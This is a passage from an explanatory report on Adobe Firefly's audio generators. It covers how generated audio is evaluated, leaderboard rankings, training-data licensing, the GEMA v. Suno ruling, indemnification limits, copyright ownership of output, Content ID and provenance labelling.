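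Blind pairwise comparison avoids some of this. Listeners hear two clips made from the same prompt, without knowing which system made which, and choose one. *Music Arena* (2025) describes a public service that collects such votes and argues that scores from one shared procedure are more consistent than those from separate studies. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. On the standard Elo scale, originally devised for chess, the chance that listeners prefer system A to system B is

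P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. But a rating only places a system among its competitors. The best of ten poor systems still comes first.

Automatic measures are cheaper, and most research papers use them. One is the Fréchet distance that appeared in the tests of Woosh and Sketch2Sound, often called Fréchet audio distance (FAD) when the clips are sound. After a neural network has turned every clip into a list of numbers, software calculates

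FAD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average lists for the real and generated clips, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are tables showing how the numbers vary around those averages. The trace, tr, adds up a table's diagonal. If each clip had only one number, the formula would reduce to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. For example, if the real clips average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The difference in spread raises the distance for a generator that keeps making the same sound, even a good one.

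The distance doesn't take the prompts into account. If someone swapped the outputs for thunder prompts with those for dog-bark prompts, the score would stay the same. The score also depends on which real recordings researchers choose, as the tests of Woosh's two editions showed.

Text-match scores such as CLAP measure how well a sound matches the prompt, but they don't directly measure whether it is pleasant or free of faults. Clark's ear-piercing whistles could have scored well because the prompt was for a descending whistle.

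For speech, researchers often use the word error rate. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, and the researchers compare the transcript with the script:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words replaced, D the number left out, I the number added and N the number in the script. In Shelley's opening line, "I met a traveller from an antique land", writing "lan" for "land" would be one error in eight words, or 12.5%. But the software might well use the context to write "land" anyway, and the error would not be counted. The measure would catch speech in the wrong language, but not a flat or inappropriate delivery.

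People can check pronunciation more reliably. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, describes one such test in its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. Reviewers judge whether marked words in a fixed set of sentences are pronounced correctly, and the score is the number of "yes" answers divided by the total of "yes" and "no" answers. Some of the words change pronunciation with their meaning, such as "wound" in "a wound that is bandaged" and "a bandage that is wound". This would be a much better test of "read" in the lamp company's script than the word error rate.

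Automatic scores and human votes can also differ because they test different tasks. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a competing music generator whose developers supplied fixed lyrics for their own automatic tests, while the public listening test required each system to write its own lyrics. The developers treat the two results as complementary, not as confirmation of each other. *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* describes a music generator trained with the help of automatic measures, and says it is debatable whether the resulting gains match what people prefer.

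### Firefly in the public rankings

Artificial Analysis runs some of the largest public rankings of generated audio, and its speech and music rankings include no Firefly model. Its *Speech Arena Leaderboard* listed 92 models in August 2026. Its *Instrumental Leaderboard*, the relevant one for Generate Music, listed 16 in September, with Mureka V9 and Suno V5.5 practically tied for first. In November, its *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* ranked the newer Suno v6 first among 13 models, but that ranking is for songs with vocals, which Firefly doesn't make.

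Artificial Analysis may not have tested Adobe's models, so Firefly's absence from its results doesn't imply that it sounds bad. Artificial Analysis mainly tests models that software can call directly over the internet, and it selects them for industry significance and competitive performance.

The partner voices in Generate Speech are ranked, and ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 was 29th in August. The last column below shows the result of applying the Elo formula to the published ratings.

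| Model | Released | Rank | Elo | Expected share of votes against Multilingual v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simba 3.2 | July 2026 | 1 | 1,229 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | April 2026 | 3 | 1,212 | 66% |
| Eleven v3 | February 2026 | 10 | 1,173 | 61% |
| Multilingual v2 | August 2023 | 29 | 1,097 | – |
| Kokoro 82M v1.0 | January 2025 | 48 | 1,055 | 44% |
| Polly Standard | November 2016 | 92 | 809 | 16% |

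Multilingual v2 was three years old when Adobe released the finished tool. It was respectable, since even the leading model would lose to it in about a third of comparisons, but it was well behind the best models, including ElevenLabs' own newer one. The gap has probably widened since. On 28 September, *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) announced another successor and reported that about 75% of listeners preferred it to competing models in blind tests. That figure is ElevenLabs' own, but by November Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* also ranked Eleven v4 first.

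Even if Firefly were included, these rankings would not settle Adobe's "studio-quality" claim. According to Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the company converts every track to a 320 kbps MP3 at 44,100 samples a second, which removes most differences in file quality. Evaluators need to hear only ten seconds of each track, so they may miss later faults. The rankings also compare AI systems with one another, whereas "studio-quality" implies a comparison with studio recordings.

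### A blind test of the claim

A suitable test would compare Firefly's output with professional recordings made for the same purpose. For music, the testers could write 100 briefs for different videos, enter each one in Generate Music and have an editor choose a matching track from a production library. For speech, voice actors would read the same scripts as Firefly. For effects, the comparison recordings would come from a studio collection. The testers would fix the prompts in advance and take the first of several variations, because picking the best would hide how often the tool fails.

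The testers would match the loudness of the two clips in each pair, leave the original WAV files otherwise unchanged, and record their sampling rates and bit depths. Half the listeners could be audio professionals using good headphones, and the other half ordinary viewers hearing the sound with its video. Listeners would choose a clip from each pair, report audible faults and judge how well each clip fitted the brief. For speech, the testers could follow *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages in which raters judged six qualities separately, including intelligibility, expressiveness and noise.

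Some pairs in a listening test should contain a studio recording and a deliberately damaged copy. If listeners can't hear the difference, a tie between Firefly and a studio recording is weak evidence that they sound equally good.

The testers would also need to decide beforehand what counts as success. One reasonable rule is that Firefly passes if its share of the votes is reliably above 45%, where 50% is a tie. If listeners had no preference, Firefly would have an 80% chance of passing with about 800 independent votes per tool. In practice the test would need more votes, because those from the same person or on the same brief are not independent. The results for professionals and ordinary viewers should stay separate, because a soundtrack that seems fine to ordinary viewers under a product video on a phone may still sound wrong to a sound engineer.

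## What Adobe's promise of commercial safety covers

Adobe advertises Firefly's output as "commercially safe", but the phrase doesn't appear in its terms for generative AI features. In practice, it refers to Adobe's claims that it has the rights to its training material, that it tries to stop its models from copying other people's work, and that customers can use the results in business. It also refers to indemnification, which Adobe offers only on certain business plans, so most people who make a soundtrack in Firefly should assume they don't have it.

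### Where the training audio came from

Adobe usually focuses on images when it describes Firefly's training data. In its Firefly FAQ, updated on 10 November 2026, Adobe lists public domain content and licensed content "such as Adobe Stock", its marketplace for stock media, but doesn't mention music, voices or sound effects. On its Generate Music page, Adobe uses the phrase "licensed audio" only to explain what AI music generators are in general.

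In October 2025, Alexandru Costin said that Adobe bought music and voice from "IP owners", which is still the most specific statement about audio. The Letter Two quoted him that month as saying that Adobe trained the soundtrack model the same way as its other Firefly models. Adobe has not named the sellers or disclosed what it paid them. It is also unclear whether the musicians and voice actors on the recordings agreed to their use in AI training.

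Recorded music usually involves two copyrights. Songwriters or their publishers normally own the one in the composition, and a record label often owns the one in the recording. "IP owners" could mean both groups or only one. If Adobe bought only the recording rights, songwriters could still object.

A dataset from GEMA, a German society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, is a more complete purchase. GEMA launched it in July 2026 with about 178,000 sound files and included both kinds of rights, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

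Even a complete licence may not satisfy the performers. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reported that the American Federation of Musicians has sued the two companies over money from AI settlements. Adobe isn't involved in that case, but its purchases could lead to a similar argument. Adobe already faces one in the Illinois voiceprint lawsuit, which a valid copyright licence wouldn't necessarily defeat.

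### AI-generated images in the training data

The main challenge to Adobe's record concerns images. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on AI-generated pictures, including some from its competitor Midjourney. Contributors had submitted them to Adobe Stock, which accepted AI images. Adobe said the AI-generated pictures made up about 5% of the training images, and that it moderates all Adobe Stock submissions to keep out things like trademarks, recognisable characters and artists' names.

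That reply covers what the pictures showed, but not how Midjourney learned to make them. Artists were already suing Midjourney for training on their work without permission, so Firefly may have learned indirectly from material that Adobe would not have used itself. Costin's statement about audio doesn't rule out the same problem, because a seller can own or control a library that includes AI-generated tracks.

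### What a training licence can't prevent

A company that trains on music without permission risks a copyright claim for copying it. A valid licence removes most of that risk. But if a generated track contains a recognisable melody from a protected song, the song's owner can also sue whoever publishes the track. Adobe's licence to train on a song doesn't necessarily allow a Firefly customer to publish a near-copy.

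Training on licensed data helps a little against copyright claims over output. In the United States, a copyright owner has to prove copying, not just resemblance. If Adobe could show that its model never had access to a song, even indirectly, it would have a good argument that any similarity was a coincidence. The argument is weaker if a licensed track imitates a famous song, or if the seller didn't own everything it sold.

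Adobe has acknowledged that Firefly's output can resemble existing work. An undated Adobe infographic quotes Dana Rao, then the company's general counsel, promising indemnification if the output "looks like someone else's work" and infringes copyright. His reason was that "we know where we got it."

Even if a court found that licensed training data could produce derivative output, Adobe's licenses would still give it a defense against claims over the training itself. Companies that trained without permission don't have that defense, so The Next Web went too far when it argued that such a ruling would make Adobe's promise worth no more than anyone else's.

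### GEMA's case against Suno

On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled on both training and output, largely upholding GEMA's claims against Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs. GEMA had sued in January 2025 over six songs, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". The dispute was about the compositions, not the lyrics or the recordings, according to *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), the law firm SKW Schwarz's summary of the 137-page judgment.

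Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the six songs. It had extracted them from YouTube by bypassing the "rolling cipher", which is meant to prevent downloads. To test versions 3.5 and 4 of the model, GEMA entered each song's lyrics, title and style, but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. It repeated the same prompt between 4 and 176 times per song and documented the closest matches, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

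The court ruled against Suno on three main points:

- **Training.** Suno trained its models in the United States, so the judges applied American law to this part of the case. They rejected Suno's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. All four factors in the legal test went against Suno, largely because its output was so similar to the originals.
- **Copies inside the model.** The judges found that the models, which were on servers in Germany, had memorised the songs. They held that this counts as copying even if the model contains no audio file, as long as someone can use technology to make the song audible again.
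- **Output.** The judges held Suno responsible for the infringing songs, not the person who typed the prompts. Suno had chosen the training data and designed the model, and the prompts left the music open.

Suno also relied on a European exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyse them. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the court accepted the exception for preparatory copies but not for songs that stay in the finished model. Suno could not have used the exception in any case, because it had bypassed YouTube's protection and so lacked lawful access.

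The judges rejected GEMA's argument that Suno had made the songs available to the public on demand, noting that some results took up to 176 attempts. GEMA won instead on a broader right of communication to the public. Morrison Foerster expects the repeated prompts to be a focus of any appeal. That seems likely, because a system that rarely reproduces a song is less obviously a substitute for it.

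The court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs, including for training in the United States. Suno must also disclose its use of them since July 2023 and pay damages of an amount not yet set. The judgment can still be appealed, and CMS, another law firm, described it in September 2026 as not yet final.

*Court rules in favour of music creators*, GEMA's own account, presents the ruling as confirmation that AI companies need a GEMA licence even under American law. That is broader than the reasoning in SKW Schwarz's summary, where the fair use finding depends heavily on how closely Suno's output matched the songs. The judges distinguished two American cases about books, against Anthropic and Meta, because the writers who sued had not shown similar output.

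Courts in Europe don't all agree about memorisation either. The English High Court found none in a Stability AI image model, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images. Getty's appeal was due to be heard in November 2026.

### What the ruling means for a licensed model

The ruling does not imply that licensed training is unlawful. If Adobe holds the rights it says it does, the findings about unauthorised training copies and bypassing YouTube's protection would not apply to it.

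The findings on memorisation and output are more relevant. If Adobe licensed a song for training and Firefly later produced a recognisable version of it, a licence that allowed analysis but not new copies might cover neither the memorised song nor the output. Adobe has not published its licences, so outsiders can't tell how it has dealt with this.

Generate Music would make GEMA's experiment harder to repeat, because its fixed prompt has no place for the full lyrics that, together with a title, identify a single song. Thousands of tracks fit a prompt for "chill" and "lo-fi" music. But if such a vague prompt did produce a recognisable song, that could weaken Adobe's legal position, because the Munich judges treated open-ended prompts as a sign that the resemblance came from the model.

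The ruling also does not show that Firefly's customers are safe. The court blamed Suno and not the user, but GEMA had not sued any users. A company that puts a generated track in an advertisement publishes the music itself, and a songwriter could bring a separate claim over that.

### The record labels' cases in the United States

American courts have not yet decided whether Suno's training was fair use. The major labels sued Suno in June 2024, in a case that now covers 560 recordings. In September 2026, Universal and Sony filed a second suit over another 60,202 recordings, after the judge said those belonged in a parallel case, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). The new suit also targets Suno's latest models. The labels argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train them on unlicensed music, Campbell reported in *Sony Music and UMG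 say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026).

Suno admits taking training audio from YouTube and argues that this was fair use, as PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) shows. On 30 October, it asked the court to pause the second case until the first has a fair use ruling. Motions that could decide the first case are due by 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

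Other disputes have ended in deals. Warner settled with Suno in late 2025, and both Warner and Universal settled with Udio, a rival music generator. Suno also announced a licensing deal with the German music company BMG within weeks of losing in Munich. Sony had settled with neither Suno nor Udio by June 2026. It then filed a second suit in New York against an AI music company, as Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reported. The defendant is almost certainly Udio, which Sony was already suing there.

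Adobe's licences will give it a bigger advantage over competitors that trained without permission if the labels win these cases. If Suno wins on fair use, Adobe will have paid for permission that American law didn't require, although it may still need that permission elsewhere.

### Safeguards and permission

Adobe says on its Generate Speech page that it has safeguards before training, at the prompt, during generation and at output. It doesn't explain there how they work for audio, for example whether it compares each new track with a database of known songs. In its generative AI terms, which took effect on 23 April 2026, Adobe (2026) says only that it "may" screen prompts and results, which gives it the right to do so but no obligation.

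In the same terms, Adobe makes users solely responsible for what they generate and refuses to guarantee that the output won't violate anyone's rights. Customers who read only the product page, where Adobe promises music "with no licensing worries", might not expect this.

Permission to use the output is much broader. Adobe allows commercial use of output from finished features, and from beta features unless otherwise noted in the product. It describes music from Firefly as suitable for anything from personal posts to national advertising campaigns. It advertises the music tool as free to try and doesn't limit commercial use to paying customers. The main restriction is that nobody may use the output to train another AI system.

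Adobe can give permission only for rights that it holds. If a songwriter recognises her melody in an advertisement, the advertiser cannot use Adobe's permission as a defence against her claim. Free users have even less protection, since Adobe (2025) provides free services "as-is", with all defects and without any warranty.

### Who gets indemnification

Adobe indemnifies customers only if they buy a plan that includes indemnification, although it often says that it indemnifies "enterprise customers". Under the April 2026 terms, customers of Creative Cloud for teams and Creative Cloud for enterprise are covered only if they have a Creative Cloud Pro Plus or Edition 4 plan that comes with indemnification. Large organisations can also get it through a separate licence for Firefly and Adobe Express, a simpler design app.

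| Customer | Commercial use | Indemnification |
|---|---|---|
| Free user | Allowed | No |
| Individual subscriber | Allowed | No |
| Team or enterprise on an eligible Creative Cloud plan | Allowed | Yes, up to $10,000 per output or claim under the April 2026 terms |
| Organisation with the Express and Firefly licence | Allowed | Yes, with no $10,000 cap in the product terms |

Adobe advertises its Firefly Pro Plus plan for teams as including commercially safe AI, but this is not the Creative Cloud Pro Plus plan in the April terms. The names are easy to confuse, so a small business should ask Adobe to confirm its coverage in writing.

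Many of the online creators Adobe wants to attract probably have individual plans, and their clients' plans may not cover them either. Output qualifies for indemnification only if someone on an eligible plan downloads or exports it. If a freelancer makes a track on an individual plan and sends it to a large company, that company's indemnification probably doesn't apply. An agency's eligible plan covers claims about the agency's own use of the output, so a client that publishes the finished video may not be protected.

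Adobe promises to defend qualifying customers against claims that the output directly infringes copyright, trademark, publicity or privacy rights, and to pay the resulting damages or settlement. The customer must report the claim promptly, let Adobe control the case and admit nothing without Adobe's consent.

The $10,000 cap makes this protection much less valuable. American courts can award up to $30,000 per work for ordinary copyright infringement and up to $150,000 if it was wilful. Adobe doesn't specify whether its own legal costs count towards the cap. If they do, a lawsuit could use up the $10,000 long before trial.

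Adobe's Express and Firefly terms also cover patent claims (Adobe, 2025). They contain no $10,000 cap, but a customer's main contract with Adobe may set a different limit.

### Exclusions that affect soundtracks

Adobe excludes claims that arise from modifying the output, combining it with other material or using it in a particular context. This could be a serious problem for audio, because people rarely publish a soundtrack on its own. The lamp company from the earlier examples might modify its lo-fi track by trimming it and lowering the volume, then combine it with a voiceover and a video.

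On the most reasonable reading, these steps don't cancel the indemnification altogether. If a songwriter claims that Firefly's melody copies hers, the alleged copying happened before the company trimmed anything, so the claim doesn't arise from the editing. But a claim that the company used her melody in a video without permission is harder to classify. Adobe could argue that it arises from combining the track with the video, even though Generate Music itself offers the two as one file.

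The Express and Firefly terms are slightly better on this point. They exclude a claim only "to the extent" that it results from a change or combination, which suggests that Adobe would remain responsible for the rest. The April 2026 terms leave out "to the extent".

Adobe also won't cover a claim based on audio or video that the customer provided, if that material would have caused the same claim on its own. For example, if someone uploaded a film clip to Generate Music without permission and the studio sued over the clip, Adobe would not have to pay, even if the generated music was original.

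### Which audio tools qualify

Even on an eligible plan, indemnification covers only the features that Adobe lists. Adobe's *Eligible Firefly Features* (2025) added text-based and voice-guided sound effects on 30 September 2025. Betas don't qualify, so the list could not have covered the Firefly app's sound-effects tool until it left beta in August 2026. Adobe may have listed sound effects when it did because they reached its Premiere mobile app on the same day.

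Generate Music and Generate Speech are not on that list, but it came out a month before their first betas, so it doesn't show whether Adobe covers the finished products. Adobe can add features to the list at any time, and a customer should check that the current one names both tools before relying on them. Music from the beta version of Generate Music in Premiere would not qualify even if Adobe covers the finished version.

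Customers also need to check which list their contract refers to. An older version from Adobe (2024), which was still on its US site in May 2026, covers only image features.

Adobe's marketing is also inconsistent about what is covered. In the infographic with Rao's quote, Adobe offers cover for "all outputs generated by Firefly". It refers only to "generated imagery" on one of its business pages and to "select Firefly outputs" on another, which is the description closest to the contract.

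### Partner models

Critics questioned the promise as soon as Adobe added other companies' models to Firefly. Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'* said the move seemed to undermine Adobe's assurance to businesses. The objection is reasonable, since Adobe can't vouch for another company's training data as it does for its own. Under its generative AI terms, Adobe offers partner models "solely as a convenience" and excludes them from the standard Firefly indemnification.

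Adobe has since extended some protection to partner models, but not for audio. Adobe's *Creative Partner Models Overview* (2026), which took effect on 8 May, lists only image and video models from Google and OpenAI. A business that uses an ElevenLabs voice in Generate Speech therefore gets no indemnification from Adobe under either arrangement.

The extra cover would not suit synthetic voices very well even if Adobe added ElevenLabs to it. Adobe's *Creative Partner Model Supplemental Coverage* (2026) covers patents, copyright, moral rights and trade secrets but doesn't mention publicity or privacy rights, which a performer would be most likely to rely on if a generated voice sounded too much like their own.

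## Owning, publishing and labelling the generated audio

Adobe allows a freelancer who generates a track in Firefly to use part of it in a company's advertisement and release the whole track on Spotify under her own name. But in the United States, she almost certainly can't stop anyone else from using the same music.

### Does the freelancer own the track?

On its product page for Generate Music, Adobe promises that it "does not claim ownership of the music you generate". This promise covers only Adobe's own claim to the music, and Adobe can't give the user a copyright that the law doesn't recognise. In its generative AI terms, Adobe warns that output "may not be protectable" and may not be unique.

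American copyright requires a human author. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concluded that purely AI-generated material has no copyright, and that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the result. Using AI doesn't remove protection from the parts a person created.

The Office compares prompting to commissioning. In one case it cites, a charity ordered a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions, but a court held that these were only ideas and didn't make the charity an author. In another, a man told a printer exactly how to redraw and combine a set of maps. He was the author, because the printer only carried out his instructions. Generate Music is much more like the sculptor, because the model generates every note after the freelancer chooses "chill" and "lo-fi".

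The best argument on the other side comes from photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court rejected the claim that a photograph was merely the product of a machine, because the photographer had posed the subject and arranged the costume and scenery. Copyright also requires very little creativity. Jason Allen, an artist who refined a Midjourney image with more than 600 prompts (Mayer Brown, 2026), is now testing how far AI users can rely on this argument.

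In its *US reply brief and cross motion for summary judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office answered that Allen had picked his favourite from several machine-made images and then "modestly revised" it. The case was still undecided in July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described it. A win for Allen may not help the freelancer, who chose a few tags and picked one of four tracks.

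The courts have settled only that a work cannot be registered for copyright with an AI system as its sole author. Stephen Thaler tried to register an image this way and lost in the lower courts. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, as Reed Smith's *Supreme Court denies certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter* reports. That left the human authorship rule in place but did not decide how much a human has to contribute.

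The advertisement as a whole is in a better position than its soundtrack. Applying the Copyright Office's principles to its parts gives roughly this result:

| Part of the advertisement | US copyright |
|---|---|
| Footage and editing | Yes, if the freelancer made the creative choices |
| Voiceover script she wrote | Yes |
| Firefly's reading of the script | Probably none in the reading itself, though the script stays protected |
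| Lamp click generated from text | Almost certainly none |
| Lo-fi track as downloaded | Almost certainly none |
| Guitar melody she writes and plays over the track | Yes, but only in what she added |

Voice-guided sound effects are harder to classify. The Office protects a person's own work if it remains perceptible in the output, and an elaborate vocal performance might leave a recognisable rhythm. Someone who imitates a single lion's roar probably contributes too little for protection. In a related dispute, Ankit Sahni sued in May 2026 over an image he had made by feeding his own photograph into an AI tool. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) treats the question of human contribution as open.

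### The United Kingdom has a different rule

British law has protected computer-generated music since 1988, even when it has no human author. The law treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author, and protection lasts 50 years. It protects sound recordings separately and does not require them to be original in the way a composition must be.

The freelancer could therefore have rights in Britain that she lacks at home, but she would have to show that she made the arrangements necessary to create the music. Adobe built the model, and in a 2006 case about a video game, the English High Court held that the player was not the author of the images shown during play. Adobe says it doesn't claim the music, which would help her but wouldn't bind a court. The British government has consulted on abolishing the rule for computer-generated works.

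### What if a competitor copies the track?

A rival lamp maker could use the advertisement's music in its own video. If the track has no American copyright, neither the freelancer nor her client could stop this with a copyright claim, though they could object if the rival also copied the footage or the script. Trademark law might help if customers had come to associate the tune with the company, but that is unlikely for a new advertisement.

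Client contracts often require a contractor to transfer exclusive rights in everything she delivers, but the freelancer can't transfer a copyright she doesn't have. She should tell the client that Firefly generated the music and promise only what she can deliver, such as the finished video and her own contributions to it. Adobe also doesn't guarantee that a generated soundtrack will be unique. In Adobe's August announcement, the creator Madeline Salazar described hers as "unique to the video I'm making", which may usually be true in practice.

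A client that needs exclusive music, perhaps for a long-running brand campaign, would do better to commission a composer.

### Can she release the track on its own?

Adobe's generative AI terms contain no ban on standalone release, so a user can publish a whole generated track by itself. Stock music licences often forbid this, as does Adobe for its Content Files, the ready-made assets it supplies with its software. Adobe states in its generative AI terms that output is the user's own content and not a Content File.

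Adobe's answers on its user forum are consistent with this but less precise. In *Firefly Generate Soundtrack (Free Credits)*, Malaka_Shashiranga5641 (2025) asked whether a long generated track could go on YouTube as a standalone music video and whether it could trigger a copyright claim. The reply was that the track could be used "any way you like", which addressed neither point. A few months later, in *Using Adobe Firefly AI sound effects in your own music*, elias86 (2026) asked about putting generated thunder or birdsong into a song for Spotify, and an Adobe community manager said this was allowed.

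The freelancer also needs a distributor, a company that delivers independent artists' recordings to streaming services. DistroKid has accepted AI-generated music from people who hold the necessary rights, while TuneCore and CD Baby have refused tracks made entirely by AI. In January 2026, Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to listeners, banned music made wholly or mostly by AI. Policies change often, so she should check the current policy before uploading.

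A user who releases Firefly audio through a distributor may have to promise that she owns or controls the recording. She has Adobe's permission to use it, but she shouldn't sign a form that requires exclusive ownership.

### How Content ID could flag the advertisement

Content ID is YouTube's system for automatically checking uploads against rights holders' recordings. A rights holder supplies a reference file, which YouTube reduces to a fingerprint, a compact description of how the sound changes over time. If part of an upload matches a fingerprint in the database, YouTube applies the policy the rights holder chose, which can be to block the video, collect its advertising revenue or just track its viewers.

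YouTube requires claimants to have exclusive rights to the reference files they submit. But its system can't determine ownership from the sound, so a false or careless registration can still produce a claim.

One possible cause is a second Firefly user with the same track. In its terms, Adobe warns that other users may generate the same or similar output, and Generate Music's ready-made tags make identical prompts more likely. An exact duplicate would also need the same random seed. Suppose the tool had N = 4 billion equally likely seeds and people made n = 100,000 tracks with exactly the same prompt and settings. The expected number of identical pairs would be about

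n² / 2N = 100,000² / 8,000,000,000 = 1.25

So at least one pair of tracks would probably match, but the chance that any other track matched the freelancer's would be only about 1 in 40,000. Both starting numbers are assumptions, so this is only an illustration.

Copying is more likely to cause trouble. Someone could take the music from the published advertisement and register it. Or another musician could build a song around the same Firefly track and register the entire song, including the part that isn't exclusively theirs. The freelancer could cause others the same problem by registering her own release, so she should decline any Content ID service her distributor offers.

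If the advertisement receives a claim, she can dispute it. The claimant then has 30 days to respond, which is a long time if the claim has blocked a video mid-campaign. She should keep the original WAV file and a record of when she generated it to support her account, although an earlier date alone wouldn't prove that the claimant copied her.

In its August announcement, Adobe promised music that users can publish "without worrying about takedowns". Adobe can control what it trains on and whether it registers generated tracks with Content ID, YouTube's system for matching recordings. That is an advantage over some music libraries, which register their own catalogues and leave customers to clear the resulting claims. But Adobe can't control what other people register or how Content ID matches recordings. It also can't prevent a formal copyright removal request, which is a separate procedure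 from a Content ID claim.

### How Content Credentials work

The downloaded track should also contain Content Credentials, signed metadata that records how a file was made. They follow C2PA, an open standard named after the coalition of companies that developed it. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* (2026) lists what the record can include: the application and AI model, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether AI generated the content or only edited it.

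To connect the record to one particular file, software runs the audio data through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters. Changing a single sample produces a completely different string. In outline:

h = H(audio)

s = Sign(k, record + h)

Here H is the hash function, h is the hash, k is a secret key and s is the digital signature. Adobe signs the record, including the hash, and the software embeds the signed record in the file.

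Anyone can then check the file with Adobe's Inspect tool. The tool recalculates the hash, compares it with the stored one, and checks the signature using the public key that matches Adobe's secret key. If both checks succeed, the record came from the holder of Adobe's key and the audio has not changed since signing. A missing record proves nothing, because the file could have lost its metadata or come from a tool that never added any.

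Adobe specifically says that it applies Content Credentials to generated music, but the evidence for speech and sound effects is more general. In August 2026, Adobe extended automatic metadata across Firefly and its other applications, including for audio and partner models. That should cover all three tools and ElevenLabs voices. But Adobe's November FAQ still refers to "certain types of exports", so a user who needs the record should check the file. Users can't switch the metadata off.

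### What happens when she edits the file?

If the freelancer adds the track to a video with software that supports the standard, the software can create a new signed record for the video that contains the track's record. Adobe describes this as preserving the history of each source. Someone who inspects the video could then see that its music came from Firefly, even if all the footage was shot on camera.

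Other software may discard a file's Content Credentials when saving it. If the software keeps them but changes the audio, the audio no longer matches the hash they contain, and the check fails. Converting a WAV to an MP3 also makes the check fail unless the converter creates new credentials. Video and music platforms usually re-encode uploads too, so the version people hear may have no credentials even if the uploaded file did.

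Adobe says it may store a copy of a file's Firefly credentials in a public cloud, which can partly make up for lost metadata. Its Inspect tool can recover the credentials from there, but only if it can recognise the file without its metadata. Adobe's explanation is mainly about images, and it is unclear whether recovery works for a re-encoded soundtrack.

Adobe prohibits users from removing, altering or disabling Content Credentials, and makes no exception for accidental loss during an ordinary conversion. Adobe seems unlikely to punish someone for exporting an MP3, but its indemnification excludes claims that arise from using output in violation of its terms. A business relying on that indemnification should therefore keep the original file and, where it can, use software that preserves the credentials.

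### Is there a watermark in the sound?

A watermark is part of the audio itself, unlike metadata, which is stored alongside it in the file. Some watermarks are audible, such as a repeated spoken message. Others make small changes across the recording that listeners can't hear but a detector can find, often even after compression. Google, for example, uses an inaudible watermark called SynthID in music from its models.

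Adobe has not announced either kind for Firefly's three audio tools. It forbids users to remove "any watermarks" that may accompany output, but that clause applies to all its generative features. In its guide to the new labelling laws, Adobe describes only metadata and says that it doesn't add visible labels automatically. An inaudible watermark can't be ruled out without testing, but it isn't safe to assume that Firefly audio will stay identifiable after its metadata is gone.

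### Who has to label the audio by law?

Two laws that Adobe cites put most of the labelling duties on companies that provide AI tools.

**European Union.** Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable form that others can detect and that is as robust as technically feasible. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to give providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, an extension that has now ended.

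Signed metadata alone may not be enough to label generated audio. The first draft of an EU code of practice, published in December 2025, called for an imperceptible watermark as well as metadata, because metadata is easy to strip. The code is voluntary, but regulators could use it as a guide to what is technically feasible.

People who use AI tools professionally have a narrower duty, which is to disclose deepfakes. The Act defines these as AI content that resembles real people, places, objects or events and would falsely appear authentic. A synthetic voice presented as a real politician's would qualify, and generated gunfire presented as a recording of an actual attack might. An anonymous lo-fi track is unlikely to qualify.

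California lawmakers postponed the start of the state's AI Transparency Act from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The Act applies to providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users. These providers must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users the option of a clear visible or audible one, and provide a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure must include the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. This closely matches the information in Adobe's metadata.

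The California law doesn't require the freelancer to label her track, but from 1 January 2027 it will require large online platforms to detect standard provenance data and make it available to users. It will also prohibit them from knowingly removing that data. This could make credentials more useful after upload, if the file still has them when it reaches the platform.

### What YouTube and Spotify ask for

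YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic content they have generated or meaningfully altered with AI. Its published examples have included synthetically generated music, so the freelancer should select the disclosure setting for the advertisement, even though the pictures are real. YouTube normally puts the label in the expanded description and uses a more prominent one for sensitive subjects such as elections and health.

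If she uploads the full track to YouTube over a still image, she may not earn anything from it, even though Adobe permits commercial use. YouTube doesn't pay advertising revenue on mass-produced or repetitive videos, and a channel of generated background music may fall into that category.

Spotify announced in September 2025 that it would show AI disclosures in a song's credits, using a format from DDEX, the music industry's data standards body. Artists supply the details through their label or distributor and can specify whether AI was used for vocals, instrumentation or post-production. For the lo-fi track, the freelancer would declare AI instrumentation. Disclosure was voluntary when Spotify introduced the system, so a missing label doesn't mean that people made the music.

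## Who the tools are for, what they cost and whose work they affect

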